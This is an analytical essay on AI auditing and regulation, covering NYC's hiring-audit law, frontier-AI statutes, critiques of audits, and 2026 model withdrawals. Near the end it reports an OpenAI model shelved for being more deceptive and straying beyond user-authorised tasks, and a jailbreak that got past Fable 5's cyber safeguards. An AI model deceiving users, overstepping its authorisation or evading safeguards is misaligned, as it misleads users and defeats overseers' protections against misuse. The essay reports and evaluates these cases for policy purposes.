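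The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency in charge of the law, mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

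The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these involved audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and stands to gain from tougher enforcement, but the two summaries of the review agree on the main numbers.

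Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the department took the 32 companies from those lists. It therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, and would have missed any that used a biased tool and published nothing.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The point about resources is fair, but the one about evidence is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints will see little evidence if those complaints are misrouted. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of looking for violations without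 waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

The sources disagree about whether the department could have looked for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The comptroller's review concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The comptroller is probably the better guide to a New York agency's powers, but employers have little reason to fear a regulator if researchers and officials can't agree on what it may do.

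This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden. He has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. WilmerHale is advising companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

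The law changed some employers' behaviour even when nobody was enforcing it. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some employers in the city stopped using the tools altogether. One employer that replied to Wright and colleagues had kept its tools but switched them off for New York jobs. This helps applicants if the tools were biased, but it may not help them much if the recruiters who replaced the tools are biased too, since no law requires recruiters to be audited.

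### The rules for frontier developers

Frontier developers now face rules that are stronger than Local Law 144 in some respects but untested in most. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), both require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage dangerous risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

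Developers will find it harder to argue that these laws do not apply to them than employers did, who could describe their hiring process differently. The RAISE Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York has opened a register for them. There are also so few of these developers that a missing framework would be obvious, unlike a missing bias audit on one of thousands of employers' websites.

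SB 53 sets weaker standards than Local Law 144. Local Law 144 makes employers use the city's formula, while SB 53 lets a developer write its own framework and decide which test results would be too dangerous. But SB 53 does require the developer to follow the framework it publishes, so one that promised not to release a model above some threshold, and released it anyway, would be breaking the law. Local Law 144 imposes no comparable duty. Because developers are bound by their promises but choose how much to promise, a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise less.

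Enforcement also depends on what officials find out. An incident report exists only if the developer notices the incident and admits to it. SB 53's whistleblower protections should help, because employees can see things that never appear in public documents. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold and negligible for the biggest developers.

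Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. New York's experience suggests that Illinois officials should decide before then who may call themselves an auditor, who checks the auditors' work, and where the public can find the reports. If officials leave these questions to the developers and their auditors, the first year's audits may vary as much as New York's did.

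The federal government has moved faster but without a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company could therefore pick an auditor whose methods it likes and then argue for standards that suit those methods. But a month is not long, and the auditor can start by learning how the company works.

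The choice to audit internal controls is also a little worrying. Michael Power complained that auditors of all kinds checked an organisation's controls instead of its work. A developer could have an excellent procedure for approving releases and still approve a dangerous model. The promise to the White House is voluntary, like the one seven companies made in July 2023, so it won't require a developer that receives a damning audit next year to change its plans.

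### Borrowing from accounting

People who want better audits often reply that accountants faced these problems long ago and solved many of them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", which works much like a financial audit. The auditor starts from a list of specific criteria, gathers evidence on each one and gives an opinion on whether the company meets it. As an example, the paper derives criteria for Local Law 144. Several co-authors worked at BABL AI, which produced 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so they had first-hand knowledge of the problems and a commercial interest in selling audits.

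A list of criteria would have helped in New York. It could have specified how to sample applicants, how to handle missing data and when to refuse to give an opinion. Two auditors of the same employer would have been more likely to reach the same conclusion, and readers could have seen which criteria the tool had failed. Such a list would help less with a frontier developer, at least at first, because evaluators have had only a few years to debate what counts as a dangerous ability, far less time than accountants have had to define revenue.

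Manheim and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing standards is not enough and can even do harm. AI changes quickly, and if many bodies each publish a standard, companies will end up with inconsistent documents that nobody follows. They propose a permanent board that would develop audit methods and keep updating them. They draw on accounting and medicines, and on aviation and nuclear power, where a missed fault can kill people.

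A board would be especially useful for frontier models, because a test that was hard last year may be trivial now. It could also retire tests that developers had learned to pass. Independent members would be hard to find, since most people who understand frontier evaluations have worked for a developer or would like a developer's business. Industry pressure is also a concern, as lobbying over a few words did great damage to Local Law 144. A board with its own staff and public funding would be harder to capture, though it would have to compete for experts with some of the richest companies in the world.

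Accounting standards also work because someone enforces them. The board that Congress set up after Enron can inspect and punish audit firms, and companies must be audited to sell shares to the public. Groves and colleagues recommended an equivalent for algorithm auditors, as Raji and colleagues had in 2022. They also wanted a regulator to keep all the reports in one place, as did Gerchick and colleagues. A central collection would be cheap, and it would have saved researchers hundreds of hours of searching.

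Neither criteria nor a board would oblige a company to act on a bad result. Financial auditors don't oblige companies to act either, but when they find that a company's accounts are wrong, investors sell their shares and regulators open a case. A frontier developer with a bad safety audit might lose some customers, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be its customers.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

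Companies sometimes act on bad results without being ordered to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

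This is close to the best counterexample that defenders of company-run testing could have. OpenAI's own staff ran the tests, the result was bad, and the company gave up a launch in a very competitive market. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024 had led to a decision not to release. The OpenAI case also suggests that an internal test can constrain a company more than a legally required audit, since an employer in New York could publish a terrible ratio and carry on as before.

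Critics can answer that customers would notice deception and disobedience. An assistant that lies about its work or does things nobody asked for is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's commercial interests matched the public's. The delay was also short. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

It is also unclear how voluntary the decision was. If the standards the model failed were part of the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53, releasing it might have broken California law. Even then, OpenAI would have been obeying a rule that it wrote and could later loosen. A harder test would be a model that customers love, that rivals are about to match, and whose only fault is that it gives slightly too much help to someone building a weapon.

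## Audits as a substitute for rules

Some critics feared that governments would settle for testing AI systems when they should be deciding which ones to allow. Better auditors can't solve that problem. Suppose New York repaired Local Law 144 so that a public body picked the auditors, vendors handed over all their data, and employers had to stop using any tool that failed. An auditor might still find that software that scores applicants on their facial movements treats every racial group alike. Employers could then keep using it without anyone having decided whether they should be scoring people's faces at all.

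### AI Now's case against relying on audits

The AI Now Institute set out this worry in its April 2023 chapter "Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits". The chapter groups audits with impact assessments, which describe a system's likely effects, and with laws that give researchers access to company data. AI Now thought these measures had some value because technology companies are so secretive, but it objected to putting them at the centre of policy, often to the exclusion of other remedies.

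The argument begins with the difference between audit requirements, which make a company inspect its system, document it or disclose something about it, and bright-line rules, which prohibit certain conduct. A company can complete an audit without changing its product. Auditors also tend to check the technical system and not the business model, even if the way the company makes money is causing the harm.

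This makes it easy for a company to treat an audit as a routine business expense, and AI Now noted that industry had welcomed audits. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Amazon had all publicised auditing tools or programmes. At a congressional hearing in 2022, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called prescriptive regulation premature and supported voluntary frameworks. Industry support is only weak evidence against audits, though, since companies may back a rule either because it is toothless or because it is sensible.

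AI Now also thought these measures shifted work onto people with few resources. Laws on data access depend on many researchers having the time, money and skill to investigate huge companies, and AI Now thought far too few did. Researchers also need the company's goodwill. In August 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Meanwhile, the company bears less of the responsibility for ensuring its own products are safe.

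The final step is that audits crowd out structural rules, which would change what companies build or how they make money. Campaigners and officials have limited time, and AI Now thought they were spending too much of it on audits. This step has the least evidence. The chapter lists many audit proposals but does not identify a stricter rule that failed because legislators chose an audit instead. The chapter is also about algorithms in general, and large platforms in particular. In August 2023, the Zero Trust framework that AI Now co-wrote covered general-purpose models too.

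AI Now still wanted officials to examine algorithms. It praised investigations such as the Australian competition regulator's inquiry into the travel site Trivago and the British privacy regulator's into the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The British regulator fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data about people in the UK. In cases like these, investigators checked whether a company had broken a clear standard that already existed, and they weighed technical findings alongside other evidence such as executives' testimony.

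AI Now also saw promise in "governance audits", which require a company to document who makes decisions about an algorithm and who supervises them. This view is in tension with Michael Power's complaint that auditors check an organisation's controls instead of its work.

### Systems that work perfectly

Part of AI Now's case rests on a question it took from another paper: would a system be just if it did its job perfectly? For example, the errors in Northpointe's reoffending scores fell more heavily on Black defendants. Even if Northpointe had made the errors fall equally on everyone, courts that used the scores to decide whom to detain would still have been locking some people up for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Measuring error rates can't settle whether that is acceptable, which is a moral and political question.

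The question comes from Gansky and McDonald's *CounterFAccTual* (2022), which mainly criticises researchers who try to make AI fair in the laboratory, especially by documenting datasets and models more thoroughly. The paper draws a comparison with an N95 face mask. The manufacturer can test how well the mask filters air, but it can't settle how careful a buyer needs to be. A hospital buying masks in 2022 needed to be far more careful than a hobbyist carpenter buying one in 2019. Similarly, whether an AI system is fair depends on who uses it, for what, and what happens when it goes wrong.

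Gansky and McDonald were pessimistic about what people can do when an algorithm wrongs them. They cited a 2017 study in which low-income Americans received inadequate or no legal help for 86% of the civil legal problems they reported. Someone with perfect documentation of how an algorithm had wronged them might still have no lawyer. Gansky and McDonald did not make this point about audits, but it applies to them too. A rejected applicant can't do much with a damning impact ratio if they have no way to sue.

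In *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Mona Sloane warned that audits could become "toothless reputation polishers" or, worse, legitimise technologies that should not exist because they rest on pseudoscience. Even an accurate audit that the company describes honestly can legitimise such a technology. By checking a tool for bias, the auditor treats it as an ordinary product that needs quality control, and people may stop asking whether the tool makes sense.

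Sloane and colleagues proposed a matrix for identifying the assumptions about human nature and ability behind a hiring tool, so that an auditor could challenge them. This would help with a tool that doesn't work. If personality games don't predict who will be a good accountant, an auditor can show that and give legislators a reason to ban them. It helps less when a tool works as intended but is still objectionable, because an auditor can describe the objection but has no more authority than anyone else to decide whether the tool should be allowed.

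### Participation as a remedy

Many reformers wanted audits to include the people a system affects. The AI Now Institute doubted this would fix much, because the proposals were still largely theoretical and a company could satisfy them with a perfunctory meeting. They would also create more work for people who had already been harmed. AI Now worried more that others would mistake participation for democratic control, which would give the industry legitimacy and weaken calls for regulation.

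A landlord who wants to install facial recognition at the front door might invite the tenants to help test it. If it fails to recognise darker-skinned residents, the tenants can report that and the landlord can fix it. But the test gives them no way to say they would rather keep their keys, and the landlord can still truthfully announce afterwards that they took part.

Gansky and McDonald were more hopeful. They thought a system needed participation to be legitimate, and that this participation had to happen through institutions with real power. One of their models was the review board that oversees experiments on human subjects. The board's authority lasts throughout the study and matters more than the forms researchers fill in. The two positions are compatible, since the landlord's tenants have no such authority. Campaigners in Washington State wanted the people whom facial recognition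 would affect to have that authority.

### Did audits delay bans on facial recognition?

Washington State is a useful test case because its legislators had to choose between pausing government use of facial recognition and regulating it, partly through testing. Biometric Update reported on rival bills in 2019, one backed by Microsoft and the other by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). A Microsoft lawyer told legislators that the ACLU's bill would block beneficial uses. That January, Joy Buolamwini, whose audit had exposed the errors in Microsoft's software, had asked the company's president, Brad Smith, about a moratorium on police use, and he declined to support one.

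SB 6280 passed the following year. The version described in the Association of Washington Cities' *Changes to facial recognition fails to bring relief for local government* (2020) provided for independent testing across race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Agencies also had to produce an accountability report before using the technology, covering their testing procedures and the rate of false matches, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280*. The bill would also stop agencies from tracking people through public places in most circumstances, according to Sophos' *Washington state Senate passes bill to rein in facial recognition*. A competing House bill would instead have imposed a moratorium of three and a half years.

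The ACLU of Washington had supported two moratorium bills, which would have given affected communities time to decide "if, and not just how" government should use the technology. It said that Microsoft had strongly supported the first version of SB 6280, and that such regulations threatened to legitimise the spread of face surveillance. When the bill became law in March 2020, the ACLU of Washington (2020) said it was extremely disappointed and would keep pushing for a moratorium. Smith praised the law's testing requirements and called it "an early and important model", according to Biometric Update. Legislators in California, Maryland, South Dakota and Idaho introduced bills with similar text. A Microsoft lobbyist also circulated a draft in Hawaii, but legislators there began considering a moratorium instead.

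This looks a lot like what AI Now feared. A company whose product had done badly in an audit resisted a moratorium and championed a law that included testing. But the law also burdened the technology's users. The state's sheriffs and police chiefs opposed it, and cities complained about the paperwork. It is also unclear whether the moratorium would have passed without SB 6280, since it may never have had the votes.

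The audits probably strengthened the campaign for a moratorium as well. The ACLU argued partly that the technology was racially biased, and *Gender Shades* was among the best-known evidence for that claim. The AI Now Institute credited *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's investigation with a pivotal role in stirring up opposition to harmful AI. Some American cities banned government use of facial recognition. So audits seem to have helped both supporters of a ban and supporters of an alternative. To find out which effect was larger, researchers would need to know how the legislators who voted for SB 6280 would have voted on the moratorium.

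### Which audits led to sanctions or changes

Audits have sometimes ended the use of a system. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with prominent examples from outside universities, and looked for what happened afterwards. They defined an audit as any independent assessment meant to hold someone accountable, which includes much journalism and legal campaigning.

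| Who investigated | What followed in some cases |
|---|---|
| Journalists | Facebook had to stop using an advertising tool for housing; officials abandoned a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Campaigners and lawyers for the people affected | A court halted welfare cuts set by an algorithm in Idaho; the British government dropped algorithms for grading exams and sorting visa applications |
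| Regulators | Fines, including £12.7 million for TikTok over children's data |
| Academics | Often unclear, though some companies improved products and some researchers withdrew datasets |
| Firms that companies hire | Mostly unclear or unpublished |

Journalists had the most impressive record. Birhane and colleagues thought that naming a specific target and making specific demands mattered more than when the audit took place or whether the auditor worked for the company. Academics often did neither, and only 14% of the abstracts of their audits of products, models and algorithms contained the word "accountability".

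The auditors' relationship with the people affected was also among the strongest influences on impact. This is some evidence against AI Now's pessimism about participation. But the people in Idaho had lawyers who could get an injunction, so they were in a much stronger position than members of the public whom a company invites to a workshop.

The review can't show how often each kind of audit succeeds. For journalism, it covers two of the most prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, and for consultancies, only three firms. Hired auditors usually keep their work confidential, so their audits may have led to repairs that were never made public. A court case or government investigation often came between the audit and the result, so it is hard to say how much the audit contributed. Some details are also questionable. For example, the review gives Clearview's British fine as £17 million,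 far above the figure in the regulator's announcement that AI Now cited.

The review also doesn't test whether audits displace rules, because it doesn't cover what legislators would have done without audits. Its examples count against the idea that audits always protect the systems they examine. Most of the dramatic results came from outsiders, though, and AI Now was more worried about audits that companies could run or absorb.

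Birhane and colleagues nevertheless accepted part of AI Now's case. They wrote that audits could not address some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance or the concentration of corporate power, and that campaigners would need moral or rights-based arguments against those. One of the co-authors, Deborah Raji, had spent years doing and designing audits.

### Tests as groundwork for rules

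Goodman and Tréhu, who popularised the charge of audit-washing, thought good audits and good rules could support each other. Their German Marshall Fund paper calls audits a "flexible co-regulatory solution", in which companies keep room to innovate while becoming more accountable. For example, a legislature could make an audit a condition of immunity from lawsuits, or a regulator could use one to help enforce consumer protection law. Goodman and Tréhu hoped algorithm audits would transform technology as financial audits had transformed business in the twentieth century.

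The financial comparison helps Goodman and Tréhu's case, because auditing company accounts didn't replace the law against falsifying them. It also suggests that their disagreement with AI Now is mostly about timing. Both sides wanted clear standards, but AI Now thought that if audits boomed first, standards would be less likely to follow, while Goodman and Tréhu welcomed the boom and tried to steer it.

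Defenders of frontier evaluations can add, as the GovAI researchers did in 2023, that some rules can't be written without test results. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes a similar argument about an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing of AI models. But it told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, as Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, and to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing unreleased models. The NYU centre saw such a test as groundwork for a mandatory system, because the test could measure when a model had become dangerous.

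This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. A legislature can ban predictive policing without measuring anything, since the objection is to the practice itself, but enforcing a ban on releasing models that make serious cyberattacks much easier requires someone to test the models. The legislature could base the rule on something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training, but that is a crude guide to danger. Many of the harms people fear from frontier models depend on what the models can do, so the critics' preference for bright-line rules is harder to apply to these models than to hiring or policing.

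Audits meant to lay the groundwork for rules could delay those rules indefinitely. Evaluators can always improve their tests, so a developer can always argue that it is too early for a rule.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems.

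Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that before Fable 5's release, the US government, the British AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. No one had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

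On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Even Anthropic's foreign employees needed one. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could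 find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tried could do too. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump's adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

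Evaluations therefore did not keep the models off the market initially, but a red-teaming result led the government to remove them, and further tests helped to bring them back. This is evidence against the simplest form of the displacement argument, since officials could have cited the thousands of hours of testing and left Fable 5 on sale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had turned into compulsory approval, which is almost the reverse of AI Now's complaint. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

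AI Now's complaint about missing standards fits the episode much better. Nobody had said beforehand what test result would justify withdrawing a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Anthropic supported giving government the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

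Another possible explanation is that the government had been fighting Anthropic since February over military use of its models. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled the company out, but Sacks denied any connection. If he was wrong, Amazon's finding was a pretext, and the episode is weak evidence about whether tests lead to rules. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the order and the evidence behind it.

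The dispute ended with more testing. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak's severity by how much the technique adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily someone could find it.

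A scale like this could provide the threshold that was missing in June, but companies would be writing the standard for judging their own products. AI Now had complained of a similar problem in auditing. Anthropic wanted strong regulation to include the resulting rules and apply equally to all frontier developers. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but, as the Center for American Progress notes, declined to publish it. The public therefore could not tell what result would keep the next model off the market.
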